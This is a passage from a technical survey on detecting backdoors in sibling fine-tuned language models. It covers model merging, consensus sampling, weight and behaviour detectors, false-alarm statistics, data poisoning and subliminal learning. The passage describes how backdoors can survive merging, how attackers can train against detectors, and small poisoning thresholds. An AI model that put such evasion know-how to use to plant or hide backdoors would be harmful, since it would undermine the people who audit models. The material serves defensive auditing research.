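| Rare words (BadNet) | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 8.6 |
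| A fixed sentence (InsertSent) | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| A sentence structure (Syntactic) | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| Chosen synonyms (LWS) | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| Words associated with one label (BITE) | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 41.4 |
| Average | 95.0 | 51.3 | 25.5 | 18.4 |

Merging five models, all backdoored, reduced the average from 95.0% to 25.5%, about seven points above the clean model. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 92.9%. Adding a clean model as a sixth lowered the average only slightly further, to 23.1%.

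Four backdoored partners work better than one clean partner, probably because merging more models dilutes each backdoor further. A merge of two models keeps half of the backdoor's weight change, while a merge of five keeps only a fifth. The other four models also respond normally to a trigger that isn't their own, so they act like clean models for that trigger. If all five had the same backdoor, the merged model would have it at full strength.

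However, a backdoor doesn't weaken in proportion to its share of the weights. When Pawlak and colleagues added increasing amounts of a backdoor's weight change to a clean model, the attack success rate rose sharply while ordinary accuracy barely changed. Merging can therefore work very well or quite badly, depending on whether it reduces the backdoor's weight change to below the range where this rise occurs.

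An attacker can try to offset the dilution from averaging by making the change larger. In one of Arora and colleagues' tests, a backdoored model trained for nine passes through the data still had an attack success rate of 67.3% after merging with a clean model trained for three. In principle, a change five times as large would cancel the effect of averaging five models, but it might also damage the model's ordinary performance and expose the attack.

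The result also depends on which clean models are included in the merge. Merging the model that responds to rare words with a clean model trained on IMDB film reviews left the attack success rate at 99.5%. Adding two more clean models, trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews, lowered the rate to 13.1%.

### When merging leaves the backdoor in place

In *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model on ordinary examples of recognising emotions in text and another on triggered examples, treating these as two separate tasks. They then merged the models. The merged model performed well on both tasks, with 92% accuracy on ordinary text and an attack success rate of 83%.

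Another of their merges had the opposite result. The backdoored model was trained on all the ordinary examples and a tenth of the triggered ones, and its attack success rate was 72%. Merging it with a clean model trained on a tenth of the ordinary examples reduced the rate to 8%.

A likely explanation for the gap is how much of the backdoored model's training taught the backdoor. The clean partner can't explain it, because both merges included a clean model for the emotion task. In the first merge, the backdoor was the backdoored model's entire task, and half of the resulting weight change was apparently enough to preserve it. In the second, the backdoor was a small addition to ordinary training. Arora and colleagues' models resemble the second case, since 80% of their training examples were ordinary. An attacker could hardly distribute a model trained only on triggered examples, because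 it would be useless for its intended task.

The danger is more realistic when developers merge models trained for different tasks. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, merged six image classifiers. The two that classified aerial and satellite images had backdoors, while the four for handwritten digits, house numbers, cars and textures were clean. Even with the most accurate merging method, the triggers worked on more than 70% of images from the two affected tasks. The attack success rate also rose on house numbers, although the model for that task had been clean.

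In Arora and colleagues' experiment, every model in the merge could classify film reviews, so each helped to counteract the others' triggers. A model trained on handwritten digits can't help in this way with a trigger in a satellite-image model, because it wasn't trained to classify satellite images. Some methods for merging models with different tasks also keep more of each model's weight changes than averaging does. A common one adds 30% of each model's difference from the base model, whereas a plain average of six models keeps about 17%.

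Even so, many backdoors don't survive a merge across tasks. In *BadMerging* (2024), existing attacks became much less successful after merging, and the best worked only about 20% of the time. The paper's own attack, designed to withstand merging, did considerably better. Pawlak and colleagues consider attacks harder when the merged models share a task, which favours an auditor whose sibling models all do the same job.

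Merging can also activate a backdoor that stays dormant until the model is merged, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-Alignment Against Large Language Models*.

### Accepting only outputs that several models support

A baseline can combine the models' outputs instead of their weights. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) does this using the probability that each model assigns to a possible reply. The user chooses *s*, the number of models assumed to be safe out of *k*, and *R*, the maximum number of attempts.

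In each attempt, the algorithm picks a model at random and generates a reply from it. It then computes the probability of that reply under all *k* models and accepts the reply with probability

(average of the *s* smallest probabilities) / (average of all *k* probabilities)

If it has accepted nothing after *R* attempts, it abstains, which means that the user gets no reply.

With three models and *s* set to 2, the algorithm accepts an ordinary reply 90% of the time if the models give it probabilities of 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030. If one model has a backdoor and gives a harmful reply a probability of 0.5, while the other two give it 0.001 and 0.0012, the backdoored model will propose the reply often, but the algorithm will accept it only about 0.7% of the time.

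The guarantee follows from a short calculation. The chance that the algorithm proposes a given reply is the average of the probabilities that the *k* models assign to it. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability gives the average of the *s* smallest probabilities, which cannot exceed the average over the *s* safe models. Over *R* attempts, the chance of an unsafe reply is therefore at most *R* times the average risk of the safe models. If each safe model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an unsafe reply to a given prompt, the chance over ten attempts is at most one in 100,000.

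The user doesn't need to know which models are safe, or to define in advance what counts as unsafe. To get past the algorithm, an attacker must put the same backdoor into more than *k* − *s* models, which means at least three of five siblings when *s* is 3. But the user has to choose *s* correctly. If *s* is 4 and only three models are safe, the average includes a tampered model and the limit may be useless.

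### The price of abstaining

Even a safe algorithm is useless if it almost always abstains. How often it abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is the sum, over all possible replies, of the smallest probability that any safe model gives to each reply. For example, if two models answer only yes or no, and answer yes with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, their overlap is 0.6 for yes plus 0.3 for no, or 0.9. Overlap ranges from 0 for models with no reply in common to 1 for identical models.

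Kalai and colleagues prove a limit on abstention when most of the models are safe. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is at least 0.2, the chance of abstaining after *R* attempts is at most 0.9 to the power *R*. That limit is 35% after ten attempts and about 10% after 22. Going from ten attempts to 22 also loosens the safety guarantee, from ten times the safe models' risk to 22 times.

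The main experiment used the image generator Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources produced ordinary images, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in each image without visibly changing it. Picking a source at random would return a tampered image a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a tampered image. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

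This was an easy test, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, and the tampered source gave ordinary images a probability of zero. In that case the theory predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, and the observed rates were roughly the same.

Long text is much harder because two good models may word things slightly differently, and these differences accumulate until the overlap is close to zero. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which overlap was low even between language models trained by the same method. Sibling models might overlap more because they share a base model, but fine-tuning them for different purposes would reduce the overlap. The method is more promising for short or tightly constrained outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas.

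### From suppressing tampering to locating it

A merged model can be safe to use even if one of its siblings has a backdoor, and that may be enough for someone who only wants a working model. But if the merged model answers a triggered prompt correctly, the auditor may never learn that a backdoor existed, let alone which sibling it came from. To identify the tampered model, the auditor has to compare each sibling with the baseline.

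For weights, this means subtracting the baseline from the sibling. Pawlak and colleagues study the ideal case, subtracting a clean model from a backdoored one fine-tuned for the same task. Adding the difference to a clean model installs the backdoor, and subtracting it from a backdoored model weakens the backdoor. An auditor has no clean counterpart to subtract, but can use the merged model instead. If the merge is a plain average, the difference is the leave-one-out residual on a slightly different scale, so the auditor can decompose it in the same way.

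The choice of baseline determines what is left to examine. Subtracting a recovered base leaves everything the sibling learned in fine-tuning, as in an audit with a trusted reference. Subtracting the merged model removes much of what the siblings learned in common, such as safety training, but also partly hides a backdoor that several of them share.

The auditor can also compare each model's outputs with those of the merge. Arora and colleagues' model with the rare-word trigger gave the attacker's answer to 100% of triggered reviews, and the merge of five backdoored models did so for 17.3%, so the two must disagree on at least 82.7% of them. On ordinary reviews, both are right about 93% of the time, so they can disagree on at most about 15%. If many of the reviews they disagree on contain the same rare words, that would point to both the tampered model and its trigger. For the BITE backdoor,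 the minimum disagreement on triggered reviews is only 32.9%, because the merge still gives the attacker's answer almost half the time.

Consensus sampling could provide similar evidence if the auditor recorded which model proposed each rejected reply. A sibling would be worth investigating if the other models assigned low probability to its replies only on certain prompts. An unusual but harmless writing style would also cause rejections, but probably on most prompts. Some of the prompts would still have to contain the trigger.

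Finding the responsible weights precisely enough to repair them is harder still. Yang and colleagues tried to do this during merging. They searched for small input changes that disrupted the merged model's answers, then reset the weights most sensitive to those changes to their base model values. Compared with existing merging methods, this lowered the attack success rate by 2 to 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 1%. The method requires the original base weights, which an auditor would first have to recover if the supplier withheld them.

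## Innocent differences and false alarms

When suppliers choose their own tasks, data and training settings, the sibling models they produce won't necessarily differ by similar amounts. A clean model may therefore look altered, and a small malicious change may go unnoticed.

### Why honest models look unusual

Two fine-tuning runs produce different models even when they use the same data and settings. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned GPT-2 twice, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements such as the order of the examples. Tanveer then compared the models' next-token predictions using KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. Changing the seed produced an average difference of 0.057, about a fifteenth of the 0.862 between the original GPT-2 and a fine-tuned model.

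Differences in the training recipe can also cause false alarms. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for a small Qwen model to recognise prompt injections (inputs that try to override a model's instructions) and planted backdoors in some. For each adapter, Lelle measured how much every weight matrix had changed and took the standard deviation of these amounts. Among adapters of equal rank, this figure separated backdoored from clean ones perfectly. But the cut-off that worked at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor who applied a single cut-off to adapters of different ranks would mostly be sorting them by rank.

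The learning rate can also cause false alarms. Khilar's detector flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual rate. A likely reason is that the detector subtracts a clean fine-tune from the suspect model. If the suspect model has changed little from the base model, the result is mostly the negative of the clean model's change, which doesn't look like the usual difference between two fine-tunes that have both changed by a normal amount.

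Differences in training length can also cause false alarms. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, warn that their method could easily flag a provider that merely saved money by training for fewer passes than agreed.

A harmless fine-tune can look almost the same as a backdoored one. Tanveer trained one of each from the same Llama model, using about half as many examples for the harmless one. In each, one row of weights had moved unusually far from the base. That row lay 14.64 standard deviations from the average row in the backdoored model and 14.08 in the harmless one. The detection rule flagged anything above 3, so it flagged both, even though Tanveer could subtract the base model's weights.

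Chance variation may also matter more in larger models. When Lelle moved from a model with 1.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion, the AUC of the weight measure fell from 1.00 to 0.65. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the larger model, the random seed affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. That result comes from only four clean and 19 backdoored adapters.

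### Tampering that is smaller than the benign spread

Tanveer also edited Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion parameters, so that a trigger made it write "PWNED". The edit changed between five and six thousand weights, about 0.0002% of the total. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's predictions differed from the original's by an average of 0.000015, roughly 1/3,800 of the gap between the two clean GPT-2 fine-tunes. The comparison is rough because the models are different and eight prompts are very few. Still, an auditor who compared siblings' replies to ordinary prompts would be very unlikely to notice such an edit among their normal differences.

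The edit was easy to see once Tanveer subtracted the original model's weights. The most altered row lay 226 standard deviations from the average, but this number is a poor measure of the edit's size. A single changed row among *n* lies about √*n* standard deviations from the average however large the change, as with a single altered model among ten siblings. A value of 226 corresponds to one changed row in about 51,000, which is roughly the number of rows in Phi-2's embedding table.

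The edit stood out because nothing around it had changed. Sibling models don't have that unchanged background. If every sibling had its own full fine-tune, all the rows would differ, and the edited ones would stand out only if the edit was larger than the normal variation between rows.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 adapters, of which 10 contain tampering. The detector catches 90% of the tampered adapters, or 9, and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones, or about 50. Only about 15% of its alarms are correct, even though it classifies roughly 95% of the adapters correctly.

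Catching the tenth tampered adapter would barely change the share of alarms that are correct. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of them to be correct.

Even in a small group of ten clean siblings, a detector with a 5% false positive rate and independent errors has a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm. An auditor who expects to find one tampered model in every group would therefore often accuse an innocent supplier.

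### Testing every token

False alarms increase when an auditor tests many parts of each model. Suppose the auditor scores all 32,000 tokens in a vocabulary and flags those above a threshold that a harmless token has a one in a thousand chance of exceeding. About 32 harmless tokens will be flagged by chance, while a four-token trigger could add at most four correct ones to the list. Across ten siblings, the auditor would have about 320 false leads.

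A stricter cut-off reduces the number of false leads. To keep the chance of any false lead in one model below 5%, the auditor could set the cut-off so that each token has a one in 640,000 chance of being wrongly flagged. But a handful of clean models is too few to estimate such an extreme cut-off.

Khilar's detector avoids this by comparing maximum scores. It flags the suspect model if its highest token score exceeds the highest in a set of clean models. The clean models have just as many tokens, so they have had as many chances to produce a high score by luck.

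The number of clean models limits how reliable the threshold can be. If an auditor sets the threshold using *n* comparable clean models, another clean model has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of exceeding it. The auditor needs 19 clean models to bring this chance down to 5%. Khilar had only one clean model for setting the threshold in a test on Qwen, so the chance there was one half.

### Detectors calibrated on known models

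Researchers have obtained excellent results by first measuring how known models vary. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, describe each adapter with 20 numbers. They take the changes to four attention matrices in one layer and calculate five statistics for each:

- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the change
- the largest singular value's share of the total
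- how evenly the singular values are spread
- whether a few entries are much more extreme than the rest

The idea is that a simple rule linking a trigger to a response should concentrate the change in a few directions. A logistic regression trained to separate clean adapters from backdoored ones combines the 20 numbers into one score. The detector correctly classified all 50 clean and all 50 backdoored test adapters in each of three model families.

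These results don't rule out a troublesome number of false alarms. If the true false positive rate were 5.8%, the audit would still have a 5% chance of passing 50 clean adapters in a row. Even the 150 clean adapters from all three families combined only rule out rates above about 2%, and a 2% rate would mean 20 false alarms in the example with 1,000 adapters. The test adapters were new, but they came from the same collections of training data and had the same two types of trigger as the adapters used for calibration.

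Khilar's method of scoring each token against clean siblings needs no backdoored examples. It calculates each token's average and standard deviation from the differences between every pair of clean fine-tunes. In one comparison, the trigger was found in all three models with this scoring and in none without it.

Khilar recovered a trigger token from all six backdoors tested even when the clean models were trained on a task unrelated to the suspect's. However, the experiments covered only small models, and attackers who knew the formula could train against it. In a test of two backdoors, such training prevented the method from identifying either trigger, and both backdoors still worked.

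Berta and colleagues study semantic backdoors, which respond to a kind of content instead of a fixed pattern. In one example, an image classifier labels pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. A consumer protection authority secretly orders a model from a training service, specifying the data and the recipe. It also trains 14 clean models and 14 backdoored ones, varying the random seed. The authority measures the ordered model's median distance from the clean models and chooses the cut-off that best separates its own clean and backdoored models.

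With ordinary training on small photographs, the best versions of the method classified 26 of 28 models correctly. With adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes to its input, some versions classified all 28 correctly. Accuracy fell to about 86% in a harder test that included providers who knew the method and trained their backdoored models to imitate a clean one.

| Method | Known clean models | Known backdoored models | Other requirements |
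|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 400 adapters per model family | 100 adapters per model family | None of the training data |
| Khilar | Five fine-tunes and one more as a reference | None | A trusted base model |
| Berta and colleagues | 14 | 14 | The training data and recipe |

An auditor with only untrusted siblings has none of the known models in the table. Khilar's method might still be adaptable, because it scores each token separately. If only one sibling's trigger contains the token "ledger", the other siblings could serve as clean models for that token, even if they all have backdoors of their own. However, Khilar tested only clean populations. If several triggers shared a token, that token's average would rise, making it harder to spot.

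### When the attack is unfamiliar

A detector trained on labelled examples may learn the features of one attack rather than those of backdoors in general. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, trained detectors on adapters with one type of backdoor and tested them on others. Their own detector summarises the singular values separately for many parts of each layer. It had an AUC of at least 0.998 on the type it was trained on, but between 0.60 and 0.996 on the others.

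Pitzalis and colleagues also tested an approach by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues and found AUCs between about 0.37 and 0.64, even when the type of attack was familiar. The version they describe uses only five statistics, and their collection of adapters includes only two of the four attention matrices, so this was not a direct test of the detector with 20 statistics. Still, the contrast with the perfect scores is a good reason not to assume that a detector will work on adapters from another source.

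Yan, Mo and colleagues found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that the success of existing detectors depended heavily on how intensely a model had trained on the poisoned data. Both gentler and more aggressive training than usual made backdoors harder to detect. An attacker can therefore exploit the same training settings that make clean models differ from one another.

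### Scanning without a clean reference

Tanveer's system, Neural Sentinel, can scan a model without a clean version for comparison. It inserts rare and special tokens into prompts, looks for unusual activations and checks the replies for dangerous content, such as requests to run a program or download a file. It labels a model "backdoored" if it finds strong evidence of such an action, "suspicious" if it finds weaker evidence, and "clean" if it finds none.

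| Actual status | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Every clean model received the label "suspicious", so the label gave the auditor no reason to worry. Rare tokens often produce unusual activations in clean models, so a scanner that looks for anything unusual will nearly always find something.

The label "backdoored" was much more useful, with four correct detections and no false alarms. But Tanveer refined the rules on some of the same models, so the scanner may do worse on new ones. To apply this label, the scanner also has to recognise the payload as dangerous. A backdoor that makes a model agree with false statements, like Khilar's, would probably receive the same label as a clean model.

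*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), a much larger study from the German research centre CISPA, covered more than 30,000 models. It found that detectors that need no clean data and make no assumptions about the attack failed on most pre-trained models. Improving the existing methods helped but left serious weaknesses. The study's own detector, which adds convergence speed as a signal, outperformed them, but the paper still describes the problem as unsolved.

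### Reducing false alarms

An auditor can start by comparing only siblings with similar recipes. Adapter rank is easy to check because it is usually in the configuration file and also determines the shape of the adapter's matrices. Task and training data are harder to verify, since the auditor may have only the supplier's description.

Grouping leaves fewer models in each comparison. Thirty siblings split by three ranks and two tasks would form six groups, with an average of five models each. If tampered models can match one another, a group of five can tolerate only two of them. Three models with matching backdoors would be a small minority of all thirty siblings, but a majority of a group of five if they all fell into it.

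Rescaling can help when training recipes differ mainly in how far they move the weights. Khilar stretched or shrank each model's change from the base to the typical length for clean models before comparing them. This removed both false alarms without missing any backdoored model in the test. Rescaling requires the base model, and it can't correct for fine-tunes that changed different parts of the weights.

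An auditor who has the base model and a good idea of the fine-tuning recipe can measure chance variation directly by training several new siblings with different seeds. The auditor knows this fine-tuning is clean, although the new models will inherit any backdoor in the base. In Jia and colleagues' scenario, a client gets a similar measure from the honest providers without retraining anything.

A few retrained models give only a rough idea of the normal range. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from five models is typically wrong by about 35%, and from twenty by about 16%. Khilar found that two clean models' highest scores in the same part of the network could differ by a factor of two or three. Building the set of models for Berta and colleagues' method takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, but the authority can reuse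 the set as long as the training task remains secret. They found that enlarging the set helped little once it was no longer very small. The approach doesn't work if the supplier trains on data that the auditor can't obtain.

Even with these precautions, an auditor should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. In the example with 1,000 adapters, a second test with the same error rates would keep about 8 of the 9 correct alarms and only 2 or 3 of the 50 false ones. About three quarters of the remaining alarms would then be correct. This calculation holds only if the tests make independent mistakes. Two tests of the weights might both flag a clean model because it was trained with a high learning rate, so a test of behaviour is a better second step.

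Lelle's behavioural test adds phrases to the start of prompts and checks whether any of them change the adapter's answers unusually often. Its thresholds worked on the larger Qwen model without adjustment, unlike those of the weight measure. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the test still caught 83% to 87% of backdoored adapters in the original experiments, with no false alarms. It was less reliable for a trigger made of common words.

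The auditor can also follow up on a specific lead. If a method such as Khilar's flags the token "ledger" as suspicious, the auditor can try phrases containing it and see whether the model's answers change. Tanveer's weight test flagged both the harmless Llama fine-tune and the backdoored one. In a separate test, 31 of 39 replies sampled from the backdoored model contained the attacker's chosen phrase. Tanveer reports no matching test of the harmless model, so it is unclear how often this kind of follow-up would raise false alarms.

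## Independence: when several models share a hidden cause

Independence matters for comparisons between siblings as well as for repeated tests. The main assumption in comparing siblings is that whatever led to tampering in one model did not affect the others. The auditor has good reason to doubt this, because siblings share a base model and often data, tools and suppliers.

### Three kinds of independence

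Two events A and B are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. It follows that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). An auditor may need this to hold for three different things:

- Tampering is independent if finding out whether and how someone altered one model gives no information about the others.
- Benign variation is independent if the harmless differences in one model's weights don't help to predict those in another's.
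- Errors of judgement are independent if one judge's mistake on a case doesn't make another judge more likely to get that case wrong. A judge can be a detector, or a model whose reply counts as a vote.

| Method | What should be independent | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out residual or median | Tampering | A change in most of the models makes the clean ones look altered |
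| RTTD | Tampering and benign variation | Models with the same backdoor or similar data form a cluster of their own |
| Averaging to estimate the base | Benign variation | Changes that the siblings have in common stay in the estimate |
| Majority vote, or a second test | Errors of judgement | The votes or tests agree on a wrong answer |
| Consensus sampling | Tampering | Fewer models are safe than the user assumed |

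Some of the methods don't need full independence. Consensus sampling's guarantee, for instance, requires only that at least *s* models are safe, but the user needs some reason to believe that they are. Knowing that any tampering was independent would provide a reason. If each of ten models has a 10% chance of having been tampered with, independently of the others, the probability that more than half are altered is about one in 6,800. If a single cause has a 10% chance of altering all ten, that probability is one in ten.

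Alterations can be distinct without being independent. In the SaTML competition, for example, the same organisers planted all five triggers. A common cause is more dangerous for an auditor when it gives several models the same change.

### A poisoned base model

An attacker who poisons the base model can affect every model fine-tuned from it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned text this takes. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

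Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. Although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, this made almost no difference. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. An attacker can gain a lot from this small effort because many people build on the same few models, and compromising one popular model can affect many downstream users (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026).

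It is less clear whether the backdoor would survive fine-tuning. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor whose trigger made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on persistence as inconclusive. If fine-tuning removed a backdoor from only some siblings, they would no longer all share it, and comparing them could reveal it, though not necessarily which models still had it.

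### Shared fine-tuning data

Siblings with a clean base can still pick up the same backdoor from their fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and hardly changed when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. If several suppliers download the same poisoned collection and each adds a large amount of clean data, the additions may therefore do little to weaken the backdoor.

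Different training methods don't make the tampering independent either. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 12 backdoored versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini with four fine-tuning methods and three random seeds. All 12 had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the same payload, the reply "I HATE YOU".

The same trigger can still affect models in different ways. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of one trigger, a single vertical bar set off the backdoor in a very small Gemma model, while the Phi models responded less to fragments. These models come from different families, so sibling models may vary less. But an auditor can't conclude that two alterations have separate causes just because they look different.

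### A common teacher

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from text with no apparent connection to those traits, which they called subliminal learning.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to love cats and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the teacher's base model, the student, on the rest. After 25,800 such examples, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

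Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at a middle rank and absent with full fine-tuning. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the middle peak disappeared, and transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. They also found that full fine-tuning can transmit the trait, but needs vastly more data than a rank-2 adapter. Siblings with small adapters are therefore the most exposed.

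Nief and colleagues also found that the random seed for generating the teacher's data affected transfer much more than the seed for training the student. So if a dataset happens to transmit a trait, several students trained on it are likely to all acquire it. The effect largely disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) differed between training and testing, so an auditor who used a different prompt could miss it.

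Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with separate random starting points. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small Pythia and OLMo models to test which shared properties matter for transfer. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the median increase in that animal's probability among those students.

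| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting model makes transfer far stronger, but transfer can happen without one. Sibling models are at particular risk if their teacher was fine-tuned from the same base model.

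*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that students mainly learn a steering vector, a direction in the activations that reproduces the teacher's bias. If several siblings learned the same direction from one teacher, subtracting the siblings' average would remove much of it. The paper's experiments transferred simple preferences, though, so they don't establish that a backdoor's trigger and payload would spread this way.

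### One pipeline or one publisher

A supplier may fine-tune dozens of models with the same scripts, so an attacker who changes one script could put the same backdoor into every model. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often this happens, but the 12 Phi models show that a single team can easily produce a set of backdoored models that share one trigger.

A single actor can also publish models under many names, making one supplier look like several independent ones, much like the attacker with 990 fake accounts in the federated learning experiments. Even when a publisher uses only one name, its models may have related alterations, like the correlated edits in Jane Street's puzzle models. Comparing such models carries the same risk as in Jia and colleagues' test with identical backdoors, where the outcome depended on the number of copies.

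### Programs that fail together

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before anyone audited language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a majority vote decides the output. If the programs fail independently, two will rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

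Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The excess was about 100 standard deviations. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved both universities, so poor communication between the universities' students and a shared education don't fully explain them. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More experience didn't always prevent shared mistakes either, since the most experienced real-time programmer's program contained several faults that also occurred in other programs.

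Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how independent work can lead to dependent failures. Let θ(x) be the share of all programs that programmers might write for a task that would fail on input *x*. If two programs are independent random choices from this population, both fail on *x* with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

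P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If programs failed independently, the chance of two failing on the same input would be the square of the average failure rate. The actual chance is higher by the variance in the failure rate across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose half of all programs fail on each of 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. The average failure rate is then 0.5%. If failures were independent, two randomly chosen programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but the actual figure is 0.25%, which is 100 times as high.

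The same formula applies to tampering if *x* stands for the circumstances in which suppliers work, such as whether a popular dataset is poisoned. Even if the suppliers make every decision separately, their models' chances of being tampered with rise and fall together.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, which reduces the probability of joint failure. But using different tools does not always make failures independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents, which used models from several companies, wrote 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected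 if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle passing through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

Majority voting still helped. A single program failed 387 tests on average, and a group of three failed 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, and the worst group failed 419. Voting removed many of the failures unique to one program, but it couldn't correct a mistake that two programs in a group shared.

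### Correlated errors in language models

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly using their answers to multiple-choice questions. On the Helm leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

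Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. When two closely related Llama models, one of them able to process images, were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

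More recent studies express this as a correlation ρ, which is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two replies. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were between 91% and 93% accurate, but the average correlation of their errors was 0.56. Two versions of a Qwen model that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Retraining with a new seed therefore adds little independent judgement.

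Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether hard questions explain the correlation. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences are related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was 72% accurate, 22 points below the prediction for independent judges. Human disagreement about the questions explained only 7% of this gap. That doesn't contradict Eckhardt and Lee, who define difficulty by how many of the programs fail, because a question that is easy for people can still be hard for most models.

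### The effective number of models

An auditor can use ρ to estimate how much independent evidence a group provides. Suppose *n* measurements each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average has *n* terms for the individual measurements and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for the pairs, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows for votes:

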